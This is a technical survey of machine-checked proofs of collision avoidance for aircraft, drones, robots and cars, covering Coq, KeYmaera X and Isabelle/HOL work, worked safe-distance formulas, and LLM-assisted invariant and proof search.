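A second vehicle starts at (10, 2), heading north, and turns left. Its radius is between 2 and 5, its final bearing between 1 and 1.5 rad and its speed between 1 and 1.2. The formulas are for a vehicle that starts at the origin heading east, so the library first rotates and shifts the coordinates. From the second vehicle's start, the target is 6 units ahead and 10 to the left, so its new coordinates are (6, 10).

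| | First vehicle | Second vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the point | 11.29 | 12.06 |
| Longest path to the point | 12.57 | 12.95 |
| Arrival window | 5.6 to 12.6 | 10.0 to 12.9 |

The two can collide at this point only while both windows are open:

```
collision window = [ later of the two earliest arrivals,  earlier of the two latest arrivals ]
                 = [ 10.0,  12.6 ]
```

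The theorem behind this is exact, like the soundness and completeness theorems for a conflict detector. Some permitted choice of radii, bearings and speeds leads to a collision at the point if and only if the windows overlap. The test can check whether one vehicle's earliest arrival falls inside the other's window, or do the same with the latest arrivals. A further theorem establishes that both checks always give the same answer.

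If the second vehicle flies at 0.6 to 0.9 instead, it arrives at 13.4 or later and cannot meet the first one at (0, 8), though they might still meet somewhere else.

### Waves of possible positions

The vertical test needs one interval for the whole encounter, so the calculation has to cover every point that both vehicles can reach. At time t, a vehicle may be at any point p for which:

```
shortest path to p  ≤  highest speed × t         (front edge)
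longest path to p   ≥  lowest speed × t          (back edge)
```

These points form a band that spreads outwards as time passes, so the team calls it a wave. A collision is possible if and only if the two vehicles' waves share a point.

Kouskoulas and colleagues cover the area that both vehicles can reach with convex polygons, chosen so that each edge of each wave follows a single formula within a polygon. Then they replace the complicated edges with circles. They do this because an exact solution is hard to find. The formulas for the shortest and longest paths change from place to place, the area may be bent or have holes, and x and y appear inside nested trigonometric functions. Checking a grid of points instead would be slow and could miss a collision between two grid points.

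| Path that determines the edge | Exact shape of the edge | Shape used |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius, then straight | Involute of a circle (the curve that the end of a string traces as it unwinds) | Circle |
| Fixed final bearing | Straight line | The same line |
| Turning all the way | Cardioid, a heart-shaped curve | Circle |

For a fixed bearing, the path length is a linear function of x and y, so it needs no approximation. With a bearing of 2.41 it is 1.411y − 0.077x, which gives 11.29 at (0, 8) as before. Near that point, the front edge of the first vehicle's wave is the line 1.411y − 0.077x = 2t.

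For a fixed radius, comparing the real path with a shorter and a longer one bounds its length. The straight line from start to target is shorter, so it gives a lower bound. A path that stays on the circle past the correct tangent point and then goes straight to the target is longer, so it gives an upper bound. The second vehicle's longest path, with a radius of 5, leaves the circle at 1.39 rad and has a length of 12.947. Staying on the circle until 1.5 rad gives an upper bound of 12.949. The straight line gives a much looser lower bound of 11.66, but following the circle for the first radian and then cutting across to the target raises it to 12.91.

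When the vehicle turns all the way, the path length is the straight-line distance divided by sinc(θm/2), where sinc(a) = sin(a)/a. The angle θm is the same for all points in one direction from the start, so within a narrow range of directions the path length is nearly proportional to distance, and its curves of equal length are nearly circles. The team divides the area into tiles, each covering a range of θm, and uses the values at the two ends of the range as bounds. For the point (0, 8), where the exact length is 12.57:

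| Range of θm in the tile (rad) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 to 3.4 | 11.69 | 13.71 |
| 3.0 to 3.3 | 12.03 | 13.24 |
| 3.1 to 3.2 | 12.40 | 12.81 |

With the widest tile, the first vehicle might seem to reach the point as late as 13.7. The slower second vehicle can arrive as early as 13.4, so the method would report a possible collision where none can happen. Narrower tiles remove this false alarm but leave more polygons to check.

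Within each polygon, the analyst looks for the smallest and largest t for which some point lies in both waves. If all four edges are straight lines, this is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Circles lead to quadratic conditions and a harder problem. General methods for polynomials exist, including the one behind quantifier elimination, but Kouskoulas and colleagues propose a shortcut that examines a short list of critical points. The overlap of the waves must first touch the polygon at one of the following:

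- the place where the two front edges first meet, if it is inside the polygon
- a corner of the polygon
- a point where a side of the polygon crosses a curve along which an edge of one wave meets an edge of the other
- a point where a front edge is tangent to a side.

The earliest of these times is the start of the interval for that polygon. A similar but shorter list gives the end. If a polygon extends to infinity, the end may be infinite too, and the aircraft must then stay apart in altitude indefinitely to pass the vertical test.

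### How far the Coq proof reaches

Only part of this chain has a machine-checked proof.

| Step | Status in the 2022 work |
|---|---|
| Path formulas and choice of tangent | Proved in Coq |
| Shortest and longest paths, collision window at a point | Proved in Coq |
| Bounds that turn wave edges into circles and lines | Proved in Coq |
| Covering the shared area with polygons | Described, without a theorem |
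| Finding the interval from critical points | Informal geometric argument, with a formal proof left to future work |
| Program that computes the intervals | Written in Julia, not generated from the proofs |
| Allowance for uncertain positions | Tried in experiments, without a proof |

The last row matters most for aircraft. The theorems treat vehicles as points and rule out only their being in exactly the same place, but horizontal conflict begins at 500 ft. If one unit of length is 500 ft, then at time 12.57 the first vehicle may be at (0, 8) while the slower version of the second is 0.75 units (about 370 ft) away on its final straight leg. This is a horizontal conflict, even though the two vehicles' windows at (0, 8) never overlap.

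Kouskoulas and colleagues have tried enlarging each wave by a disc to represent errors in position, which adds little computation. A disc of 500 ft would account for the size of the puck in the same way. The library contains around 40,000 lines of proof, but neither this enlargement nor the search for critical points has been proved correct, so the intervals for turning aircraft are still an unproved input to the vertical theorem.

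It is also safer to take the formulas from the Coq files than from the printed article, because Coq does not check the copies that people type into a paper. The 2020 version first appeared with the wrong conditions in two of its equations, and a correction followed.

### A turning drone and a stationary obstacle

Adler and Jeannin's *Formal Verification of Collision Avoidance for Turning Maneuvers in UAVs* simplifies the problem differently, by letting only one vehicle move. It derives safe regions for a fixed-wing drone that turns to avoid a stationary object, such as a hovering aircraft. Following the method used for vertical advisories, it gives both an implicit and an explicit formulation of these regions. Researchers had recently begun to check neural networks for collision avoidance against proved safe regions, but such regions existed only for climbs and descents.

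The drone turns left through an angle θ of less than 90° and then flies straight. Its speed and turn radius R are constant, and it must stay at least r_p from the obstacle. With the origin at the centre of the turn and the drone starting at (R, 0), the explicit region has three cases:

| Position of the obstacle (x, y) | The obstacle is safe if |
|---|---|
| Level with the start or behind it: y ≤ 0 | It is more than r_p from the start |
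| Beside the arc: 0 < y ≤ x tan θ | Its distance from the centre of the turn is less than R − r_p or more than R + r_p |
| Beyond the arc: y > 0 and y > x tan θ | It is more than r_p to either side of the straight leg |

Suppose a drone flies at 200 ft/s towards an obstacle straight ahead, with r_p = 500 ft. ACAS Xu can order a turn at 1.5° or 3° per second. The obstacle is at a distance D ahead, so it is √(R² + D²) from the centre of the turn, and the second case gives the least distance at which the turn is still safe:

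```
D > √( (R + r_p)² − R² )

3° per second:      R = 3,820 ft      D > 2,017 ft    (10 s of flight)
1.5° per second:    R = 7,639 ft      D > 2,809 ft    (14 s of flight)
```

The drone has to keep turning for at least 28° at the faster rate or 20° at the slower one. Adler and Jeannin acknowledge that their region depends on the turn's final angle, while ACAS Xu specifies a turn rate but not where the turn ends. Their model also assumes that the drone starts its turn at once and follows the arc exactly. To deal with both problems, they planned a safeable region, in which the drone continues on roughly its old course for a while and then turns as sharply as it can in either direction.

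They proved in KeYmaera X that the implicit region is safe. They had a geometric argument that it is equivalent to the explicit region, and a formal proof of this was in progress. Their result proves that the drone keeps a distance from a fixed obstacle, while the Coq theorems cover two moving vehicles but do not prove any distance between them.

### Geometry that a prover does not accept as drawn

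Later work computed the drone's explicit region automatically. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* replaces the circle around the drone with a hexagon that contains it, because the method works only for polygons. As a polygon moves without rotating, the edge of the area it sweeps mostly follows the paths of two opposite corners. The pair changes when the direction of travel becomes parallel to a side, and the method then also tests whether the obstacle is inside the polygon itself.

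The method took half a second for the turn with specific numbers and 45 seconds with symbols throughout. General quantifier elimination had not finished three of the four versions after more than eight hours. On the fourth, with specific numbers, it returned a wrong answer after 40 minutes.

The corner method had been proved correct on paper, and moving that proof into a prover caused much the same trouble as the two tangents had in Coq. *Automatic Certification of the Active Corner Method for Collision Avoidance*, by Kheterpal, Slagel and colleagues, describes a Python program that writes a theorem and a PVS proof for each trajectory. The paper proof involved sliding a copy of the polygon along the path until an interior point lay on its centre line, which is easy to see but awkward to formalise. The team instead used inequalities for the polygon's sides together with the mean value theorem,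 which limits how far a curve can rise or fall when its slope is bounded.

While working in PVS, the team also found that single-piece trajectories need a condition they had thought necessary only for trajectories made of several pieces. Each part of the proof covers a stretch of the path on which the same two corners matter, and the curve has to be held constant outside that stretch. Without this condition, some cases couldn't be proved because they had real counterexamples. On a curve that bends upwards, an obstacle that the vehicle would hit can lie below the paths of both corners. The automatic proofs currently cover only rectangles, not the hexagon around the turning drone.

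Liu, Fulton and colleagues had a similar experience in an earlier Coq project, *Verifying an Aircraft Proximity Characterization Method in Coq* (2013). They formalised an existing method for describing how close aircraft are to one another, together with the kinematics, geometry and real analysis behind it. They found and corrected several mistakes in the informal description, and made its results more precise by stating when each one holds.

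More recent work in Rocq avoids angles. Bertot and Portet, in *Formally Verifying a Vertical Cell Decomposition Algorithm*, prove the correctness of a program that divides an area containing straight, fixed obstacles into triangular and trapezoidal cells whose interiors are free of obstacles. A vertical line sweeps across the area from left to right, and the program closes old cells and opens new ones at each end of an obstacle. To decide whether a point is above or below an obstacle, it checks the sign of a determinant, which needs only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The program does all its calculations with exact fractions, so it involves no arctangents or branch cuts.

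Special cases still took much of the effort. Bertot and Portet first proved the program safe on the assumption that no two obstacle ends lie on the same vertical line. Removing that assumption required long additional proofs, and the whole development now has almost 15,000 lines. It doesn't yet include a proof that the cells cover the whole area, and a program that returned no cells would also satisfy the safety theorem. In tests the cells did cover the area. A larger program already uses them to plan smooth paths for a robot, though those paths have no formal proof so far.

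## Proving safety of curved flight by invariants

The Coq library for turning aircraft starts from explicit formulas for each path. Another approach is to find an invariant, a condition that stays true once it is true, without solving the equations of motion. If the invariant holds at the start and rules out a collision, the aircraft will not collide as long as they follow those equations.

*Formal Verification of Curved Flight Collision Avoidance Maneuvers* (Platzer and Clarke, 2009) gives a practical reason to avoid solving the equations of motion. Mathematica's solution for two turning aircraft ran to many lines of sines and cosines, and it divided by the turn rate, so it was undefined for straight flight.

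### The differential invariant rule

A differential equation gives the direction of motion at every state. Platzer (2013), in *Differential Equations & Differential Invariants*, pictures these directions as a field of arrows. If no arrow leads from a safe state to an unsafe one, a motion that starts safe stays safe. For a condition of the form g ≥ 0, the rule is:

```
To prove that g ≥ 0 stays true along x′ = f(x):

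1.  Check that g ≥ 0 at the start.
2.  Differentiate g, and replace x′ by f(x).
3.  Check that the result is ≥ 0 in every state the model allows.
```

The mean value theorem justifies the rule. If g fell from zero or more to a negative value, its derivative would be negative at some moment in between, which step 3 excludes. For an equation g = 0, the derivative must be exactly zero.

Take a point that moves in a circle around the origin:

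```
x′ = −y,   y′ = x

(x² + y²)′  =  2x·x′ + 2y·y′  =  −2xy + 2xy  =  0
```

The value of x² + y² never changes, so a point that starts at (3, 4) is always 5 units from the origin. The solution is x = 3 cos t − 4 sin t, with a similar formula for y, but the proof doesn't use it. The proof uses only sums and products, which quantifier elimination can handle.

Step 3 covers every state the model allows, including those where g is negative. *Differential Equations & Proofs* (Platzer, 2013) shows that checking only the states where g ≥ 0 already holds can prove false statements. For example, let x′ = 1 and y′ = y, and take the condition −(x − y)² ≥ 0, which holds only when x = y. The derivative of the left side, −2(x − y)(1 − y), is zero whenever x = y, so the condition passes this check. But if x and y both start at 1, then one second later x is 2 and y is about 2.72, so the condition no longer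 holds.

A differential cut is a sound way to use extra assumptions. The user first proves that a condition is invariant, then adds it to the conditions that every state satisfies, so that step 3 can use it.

### The roundabout manoeuvre

In a roundabout manoeuvre, aircraft on conflicting courses circle a common point until they can continue safely. Using their model checker, Platzer and Clarke had found starting paths on which the classical version ends in a collision. In their replacement, aircraft follow a curved path that joins the circle along a tangent, instead of changing direction instantly.

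Let A and B be the aircraft's positions seen from above, and d and e their velocities. The symbol ⊥ turns a vector left by 90°, so (d₁, d₂)⊥ = (−d₂, d₁). With turn rates ω and ρ, positive for left turns, the equations are:

```
A′ = d,   d′ = ω·d⊥
B′ = e,   e′ = ρ·e⊥
```

Each velocity changes at right angles to itself, so its direction turns while the speed stays constant. These equations contain no sines or cosines.

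The manoeuvre has a required separation p, a larger distance f at which the aircraft must begin to cooperate, and a circle of radius r around an agreed centre C.

| Phase | Motion | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Free flight | Any turns, while the aircraft are at least f apart | They are still at least f apart |
| Agreement | None, as it takes no time in the model | Both head for C from a distance of √3·r |
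| Entry | Right turn of radius r through 60° | They stay at least p apart and reach the circle along a tangent |
| Circling | Left turn of radius r around C | They stay on tangents, and the distance between them is constant |
| Exit | Straight flight | They stay at least p apart and eventually reach f again |

The circling phase shows how a differential cut works. The derivative of |A − B|² is 2(A − B)·(d − e), which can be negative for two aircraft that turn in arbitrary places. The proof therefore begins with the tangent condition:

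```
d = ω(A − C)⊥     and     e = ω(B − C)⊥
```

This condition is invariant because both sides of the first equation have the derivative ω·d⊥, and both sides of the second have ω·e⊥. Subtracting the two equations gives d − e = ω(A − B)⊥. The relative velocity d − e is therefore at right angles to the line between the aircraft, so the derivative of |A − B|² is zero and the distance stays constant.

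The tangent condition also makes the exit safe. If both aircraft straighten out at the same moment, the distance between them t seconds later is √(1 + ω²t²) times what it was, so it only grows. Platzer and Clarke instead show that the two straight exit paths never cross.

During entry, each aircraft stays exactly r from the centre of its right turn, but this alone doesn't keep it away from the other aircraft. The separation proof uses a cruder invariant: an aircraft flying at speed b is never more than b·t from where it was t seconds earlier, however it turns. A 60° arc has length πr/3, so the two aircraft come closer by at most 2πr/3. This gives:

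```
f = √2 · (p + 2πr/3)
```

The factor √2 appears because the proof replaces the ordinary distance with the larger of the east–west and north–south distances, which makes the arithmetic simpler.

Platzer and Clarke join the phases by showing that each one ends in the conditions that the next one assumes. The exit continues until the aircraft are f apart, so free flight can resume and the cycle can repeat any number of times. Their final theorem is that aircraft that start at equal speeds and at least f apart always stay at least p apart. Joining the phases this way also allows a different entry procedure, provided it keeps the aircraft at least p apart and reaches the tangent condition within a fixed time.

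### Cooperation, timing and wasted space

The proof assumes that both aircraft fly at the same speed and altitude, agree on a centre and radius without any delay, and change phase at the same instant. If one leaves the circle a few seconds early, the exit proof no longer applies. The modelled path is smooth, but the turn rate jumps because the model switches instantly from a right turn to a left turn. A real aircraft needs time to roll from one bank to the other.

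The crude bound on the entry phase also takes up a great deal of airspace. Suppose two aircraft meet head-on and p is 5 nmi. They begin their turns 2√3·r apart, and this distance must be at least f:

```
2√3·r  ≥  √2 · (5 + 2πr/3)       so   r ≥ 14.1 nmi
without the factor √2:                 r ≥ 3.7 nmi
```

With the larger radius, the aircraft start turning almost 49 nmi apart and never come closer than 28 nmi. In this symmetrical case, they circle at opposite ends of a diameter, so a radius of 2.5 nmi would be enough to keep them 5 nmi apart.

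Platzer and Clarke calculate that a suitable radius exists only if the angle between the aircraft, seen from the point where their paths cross, is more than 117.5°, or 74.4° without the factor √2. Head-on aircraft are at 180°. For courses that cross at right angles, no radius satisfies the stricter condition, and the model discards the run at the agreement phase. The theorem remains true but doesn't show that those aircraft avoid a collision. Platzer and Clarke mention that other choices of centre are possible but harder to compute.

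### Many aircraft with separate circles

A shared roundabout also becomes harder to verify as more aircraft join. Platzer and Clarke proved separation for up to five aircraft in a simplified version where aircraft turn instantly on entry. The proof took KeYmaera 10 seconds for two aircraft and 31 minutes for five, which form ten pairs.

Loos, Renshaw and Platzer, in *Formal Verification of Distributed Aircraft Controllers* (2013), remove the shared circle and the limit on the number of aircraft. Each aircraft reserves a disc of airspace in which it can circle, and no other aircraft may enter that disc. They prove that the discs stay apart and that every aircraft stays inside its own.

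In the version called Big Disc, let m be the radius of the tightest circle an aircraft can fly. Its disc has radius 2m and moves with it, centred on the aircraft, during free flight. When two discs come within p of each other, both stop moving and each aircraft circles inside its own. Let D be the centre of the disc and T the centre of the tightest turn available in the current circling direction. The main invariants are:

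```
discs apart:       |D₁ − D₂|  ≥  2m₁ + 2m₂ + p
aircraft inside:   |D − T|    ≤  m
```

An aircraft is m from T, so it is at most 2m from D and therefore inside its disc. In the tightest turn, T and D are both fixed, so the second condition stays true. For an aircraft flying at 240 knots and turning at 3° per second, m is 1.27 nmi. With p = 5 nmi, two such aircraft begin to circle when they are 10.1 nmi apart.

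The aircraft no longer have to start circling at the same time. If a third aircraft approaches two that are already circling, the discs of those two are stationary, and the newcomer must begin its own circle before its disc comes too close to theirs. The other two need not respond or even know that it is there. Aircraft may also have different speeds and turning circles, but each keeps a constant speed.

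Small Discs saves space by halving the radius to m. The disc lies to the left or right of the aircraft, which flies along its edge if it has to circle. An aircraft can move its disc to the other side to avoid an unnecessary manoeuvre, provided there is room. This brings back the need for some coordination, because two neighbours' discs could overlap if both moved at once. The model therefore allows only one aircraft to change sides at a time.

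Loos and colleagues proved both versions in KeYmaeraD, a prover for systems with any number of participants, using scripts of 330 and 309 lines. The proofs use statements of the form "for all aircraft i and j" instead of listing every pair, so they don't get longer as aircraft are added. Both theorems establish only that the aircraft stay separated, and don't rule out aircraft circling until they run out of fuel.

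### Planar flight in Isabelle/HOL

In the example by Huerta y Munive, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Automated Verification for Cyber-Physical Systems in Isabelle/HOL*, only the ownship manoeuvres. The intruder flies straight at the same altitude, and both speeds are constant. The ownship is always at the origin, with x pointing ahead and y to the left. The intruder is at (x, y), and θ is its direction of flight relative to the ownship's. If vo and vi are the two speeds and ω is the ownship's turn rate, then:

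```
x′ = vi·cos θ − vo + ω·y
y′ = vi·sin θ − ω·x
θ′ = −ω
```

The terms with ω appear because the whole coordinate system turns with the ownship. The model keeps its sines and cosines, as Isabelle/HOL permits.

The controller has two modes, each with its own test:

```
straight, ω = 0, if I:    vi·sin θ·x − (vi·cos θ − vo)·y  >  vo + vi
turning,  ω = 1, if J:    vi·ω·sin θ·x − vi·ω·cos θ·y + vo·vi·cos θ  >  vo·vi + vi·ω
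```

In each mode, the left-hand side of the corresponding test has derivative zero, so a test that holds at the start of the mode holds throughout. If I holds, the intruder will pass more than 1 unit from an ownship that flies straight. If J holds, the intruder's path stays more than 1 unit outside the ownship's turning circle.

The program `flight` repeats two steps any number of times: the controller chooses a mode, then the aircraft move for any length of time. Huerta y Munive and colleagues prove this Hoare triple, which means that if the condition on the left holds before the program runs, the condition on the right holds afterwards:

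```
{ x² + y² > 0 }   flight   { x² + y² > 0 }
```

A collision in this theorem is x² + y² = 0, which means that both aircraft are at exactly the same point. Two aircraft one inch apart would count as safe. The tests themselves are stronger, since each implies x² + y² > 1. A short calculation by hand shows how to obtain any separation distance r:

```
I:   same left-hand side  >  r·(vo + vi)
J:   same left-hand side  >  vo·vi + r·vi·ω

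{ x² + y² > r² }   flight   { x² + y² > r² }
```

The left-hand sides are still constant, so the central step of the proof doesn't change. With r = 500 ft, the theorem would rule out horizontal conflict, but the controller could act in fewer states.

Even the original tests reject many states. If the intruder approaches exactly head-on, both I and J are false at every distance. Both are also false if it flies in the opposite direction and passes 2 units to the right, although I is true if it passes 2 units to the left. The model has no further run when neither test passes, so the triple does not imply that the controller always has a safe choice. A practical version would need at least the mirror-image tests and a right turn.

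### When to use an invariant

Invariants are most useful when the motion has no formula simple enough to work with. The bound used for the roundabout's entry phase holds even if a pilot changes the turn rate continuously, whereas the Coq formulas require a fixed radius. An invariant also covers unlimited time, so the proof doesn't have to find the closest approach.

Explicit formulas are better than invariants for questions about time. An invariant can show that two aircraft will never be too close, but it does not by itself show when a conflict would begin or end, and the vertical test in Coq needs those times. Formulas can also waste less space. The Coq theorem about arrival at a point is exact, while the roundabout's bound requires a much larger circle than some encounters need.

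The main difficulty is finding the invariant. Platzer and Tan (2019), in *Differential Equation Invariance Axiomatization*, prove that the axioms of differential dynamic logic are complete for a wide class of conditions, so any condition in the class that is invariant can be proved invariant. A user or a search program must still choose the condition.

### Finding invariants automatically

Automatic search for invariants dates from the same time as the roundabout proof. Platzer and Clarke's *Computing Differential Invariants of Hybrid Systems as Fixedpoints* (2009) describes an algorithm that repeatedly finds an invariant and adds it to the model's assumptions, which makes the next one easier to prove. They tested it on aircraft roundabouts, trains and cars. A later project, *Differential Radical Invariants*, generated conserved quantities of aircraft motion automatically and used them in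 a monitor that offers pilots safe turns when it predicts a collision.

Since 2025, researchers have also used large language models to propose invariants, which a separate program then checks. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 systems with up to eight variables. The model had to find a barrier certificate, a function that is zero or less at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one. For continuous motion, the function must also be strictly decreasing along any path wherever it equals zero, so that no path can lead from a starting state to an unsafe one. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of the systems with a single prompt, and 90 when given similar solved examples and feedback from failed checks. ChatGPT-4o improved from 17 to 46 with the same help.

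Work on KeYmaera X has moved from single functions to complete proofs. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) chose five problems that the prover's existing automation could not solve. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote proof scripts, KeYmaera X ran them, and the model summarised what had gone wrong before trying again. This method proved all five, for about $6 to $16 each. When the model received the full record of earlier attempts instead of a summary, it proved only two.

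One of the five problems concerns populations of predators and prey, to which a forest department may add animals at unpredictable intervals. GPT-5 found the population sizes at which births and deaths balance, used a differential cut to prove that they stay constant, and supplied an invariant for the repeated decisions. A mistaken proposal, like a faulty tactic, could not have produced a false theorem. None of Kabra and colleagues' problems involved an aircraft; the closest was a train with air brakes. Both studies used models now more than a year old, so the reported success rates probably understate what current models can do.

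## Braking and steering proofs for robots and cars

Part of the problem is easier for ground vehicles than for aircraft, because a robot or car can usually brake and stay where it is, while an aeroplane must keep flying. Stopping does not prevent every collision, however, because someone else may drive into the stationary vehicle. No controller can rule that out, so the modeller must decide which collisions count as the vehicle's fault before proving anything.

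### Who is to blame for contact

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2017) gives four answers and proves each in KeYmaera X. The paper models the robot as a point that drives forwards along circular arcs. It enlarges every obstacle by the robot's size, so the robot touches an obstacle when the distance between them is zero.

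| Property | What the robot must do | What it assumes of obstacles | Contact it may still suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | Never touch an obstacle | They never move | None |
| Passive safety | Touch nothing while it is moving | A top speed V | An obstacle runs into the stopped robot |
| Passive friendly safety | Also leave obstacles enough room to stop | V, a minimum braking power b_o and a maximum reaction time τ | An obstacle has room to stop but doesn't |
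| Passive orientation safety | Touch nothing it could see when it chose its path, and stay inside the area it saw | V for visible obstacles; hidden ones keep out of its way | A hidden obstacle runs into it |

Let p and o be the positions of robot and obstacle, and v the robot's speed. The main conditions are:

```
static:              |p − o| > 0
passive:             v ≠ 0  →  |p − o| > 0
passive friendly:    v ≠ 0  →  |p − o| > V²/(2·b_o) + τ·V
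passive orientation: v ≠ 0  →  |p − o| > 0  or
                               (o was out of sight and the robot is still in the area it saw)
```

A robot with only passive safety may pull out in front of a cyclist and stop one metre away. If the cyclist rides at 5 m/s, takes a second to react and brakes at 2.5 m/s², passive friendly safety requires the robot to leave 10 m. The theorem for passive friendly safety therefore has a second half, which states that the obstacle can avoid a collision by stopping, without having to steer. This half has the form ⟨α⟩ Q, which means that at least one run of α ends with Q true.

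Passive orientation safety suits roads better than passive safety, which would require a robot to stop when something comes up close behind it, even if driving on would be safer. But passive orientation safety also shifts responsibility to road users the robot cannot see. If a child runs out from behind a parked van, the theorem gives no protection until the child is visible and the robot has taken the child into account in choosing a path.

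### The braking condition

The robot's controller makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. Before it speeds up or chooses a new curve, it must check that the robot could still stop in time if the next decision came as late as possible. In the worst case, the robot accelerates at its maximum rate A for the whole interval and then brakes at b:

```
distance before braking:    εv + Aε²/2
speed at that moment:       v + Aε
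braking distance:           (v + Aε)²/(2b)  =  v²/(2b) + (A/b)(εv + Aε²/2)

safe if:   distance  >  v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)
```

Suppose a robot is moving at v = 10 m/s, can brake at b = 5 m/s² and accelerate at A = 2 m/s², and has a control cycle of ε = 0.1 s. If it accelerates for one full cycle, it travels 1.01 m and reaches 10.2 m/s, then needs another 10.40 m to stop, a total of about 11.4 m. If the obstacle is closer than that, the controller must not accelerate, but it may always brake.

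The loop invariant is that the robot's distance to the obstacle always exceeds v²/(2b), its stopping distance at speed v and braking deceleration b. For curved paths, Mitsch and colleagues use differential invariants to show that, however the robot steers, it stays inside a square centered on its earlier position, with a half-width equal to the distance driven since then.

Using squares requires extra space. As in the roundabout proof, the distance is the larger of the two coordinate differences, so an obstacle diagonally ahead has to be 16.1 m away instead of 11.4 m. Tight turns require even more unnecessary space. A robot circling at 4 m/s with a radius of 0.32 m is never more than 0.64 m from where it started, but the condition reserves 4 m for each second of delay. Another theorem allows the robot to use the obstacle's distance from the circle instead.

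Another version replaces A with the acceleration the robot chooses. At 11.2 m from a wall, the robot in the example can't accelerate fully but can hold its speed, because that requires just over 11 m.

The derivation also shows a gap in the dynamic window algorithm, the 1997 robot-steering method that inspired the model. The algorithm allows any speed from which the robot can brake before the obstacle, but it ignores the delay. At 10.5 m from the wall, the robot passes this test because it needs only 10 m to brake. If it keeps its speed for another 0.1 s before braking, it hits the wall.

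### Moving obstacles, sensor errors and weak brakes

An obstacle may approach at its top speed V during the whole time the robot needs to react and stop:

```
stopping time:      ε + (v + Aε)/b           =  0.1 + 10.2/5   =  2.14 s
extra distance:     V × stopping time        =  2 × 2.14       =  4.3 m      for V = 2 m/s
```

Each imperfection changes the formula differently. The last three rows below each modify the moving-obstacle case separately, as the published theorems do.

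| Situation | Change to the formula | Distance required |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | None | 11.4 m |
| Obstacle moves at up to 2 m/s | Add V × stopping time | 15.7 m |
| Position is wrong by up to 0.5 m | Add 0.5 m | 16.2 m |
| Measured speed of 10 m/s is wrong by up to 0.5 m/s | Use v = 10.5 m/s | 17.0 m |
| Brakes may deliver only half their power | Use b = 2.5 m/s² while braking | 30.2 m |

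Poor braking matters much more here than imprecise sensors. Braking power is also harder to bound in advance, because friction depends on tyres, rain and ice. The theorem holds for any positive lower limit on braking power, but someone has to supply a limit that the vehicle's actual braking power never falls below.

The formula is more reliable than the article's printed examples. For a robot and obstacle that both move at 1 m/s, with A = b = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.05 s, the article lists a safe distance of 0.61 m, which is the figure for a stationary obstacle, but the formula gives 1.70 m.

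These proofs deliberately allow obstacles to change direction instantly, and to do so many times between two of the robot's decisions. A separate theorem covers any number of obstacles, each with its own top speed.

Passive orientation safety also requires that the robot be able to stop before it leaves the area it can see. If its field of vision is γ radians wide and its turning circle has radius r, the visible part of its path is γr long. The robot in the example must see 11.4 m of its path, so with a 30° field of vision it needs a turning radius of at least 21.8 m.

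### Reaching the goal

A robot that never moves satisfies all four safety properties. To show that a controller is useful, Mitsch and colleagues also prove liveness, which means that the robot can reach its goal. In their basic liveness theorems, they prove that at least one run of the model succeeds.

A robot driving in a straight line to a waypoint must have a region as its goal rather than a point, because the controller cannot choose exactly when to start braking. If the robot approaches at 2 m/s with the same brakes and delay, the region must be more than 0.6 m long. The theorem is that some run enters the region and no run overshoots it.

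Other road users make liveness much harder to prove, since an obstacle can stop in the middle of an intersection and stay there. The theorem for crossing an intersection therefore assumes that the obstacle keeps moving at some minimum speed. Safety doesn't need this assumption, which is one reason to prove safety and liveness separately. The script for the intersection proof has 234 lines, compared with 12 for passive safety. Stronger versions prove that every run meets a deadline, but they restrict when the controller may brake or wait.

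### Following distance in traffic law

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep far enough back to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front brakes hard, but it gives no formula. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, derive one in Isabelle/HOL. In their model, both cars brake fully at the same moment until they stop. Let v_e and b_e be the speed and braking power of the following car, and v_o and b_o those of the car ahead. Three distances matter:

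```
d_own    =  v_e²/(2·b_e)                        stops before the other car's present position
d_rest   =  v_e²/(2·b_e) − v_o²/(2·b_o)         comes to rest behind the other car
d_moving =  (v_e − v_o)² / (2·(b_e − b_o))      never touches it while both are moving
```

Many earlier rules used d_rest, usually assuming that all vehicles brake equally well. This distance can be too short if the following car is faster but has better brakes. Suppose it travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the car ahead travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². Then d_rest is 6.25 m. If the cars start 10 m apart, the gap after t seconds is 10 − 10t + 2t², which reaches zero after 1.4 s. The cars collide before either has stopped, even though the following car's calculated stopping point is 3.75 m behind the other's. The safe minimum here is d_moving, 12.5 m.

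The complete rule is:

```
if the gap exceeds d_own:                               safe
else if b_e > b_o, v_e > v_o and the follower
     would stop first:                                  safe exactly when gap > d_moving
else:                                                   safe exactly when gap > d_rest
```

Rizaldi and colleagues proved this checker sound and complete. An earlier KeYmaera proof of adaptive cruise control used d_rest to define safety and assumed the cars had equal brakes. Their Isabelle proof justifies that definition for equal brakes and shows what to use when the brakes differ.

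The team also used Isabelle to generate a program from the checker and ran it on 3.9 million data points from US Highway 101. It classified 99.74% of them as safe. A version that allows for measurement errors of up to 0.125 in its inputs classified only 90.92% as safe, because it returns "safe" only if the situation is safe for all possible input values within that error. Both figures assume zero reaction time, which is optimistic even for an automated car and much more so for the human drivers in the data. At 30 m/s, a car travels 30 m during a one-second delay.

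Other traffic rules involve a sequence of actions as well as a distance. The 2018 survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* describes an Isabelle/HOL formalisation of part of Germany's overtaking rules. The formalisation uses temporal logic to state the required order of actions.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems that Intel had acquired, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). If every vehicle follows them, no collisions should occur. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the safe distance is:

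```
d  =  ρ·v_r + Aρ²/2 + (v_r + Aρ)²/(2·b_min)  −  v_f²/(2·b_max)        (or 0, if this is negative)
```

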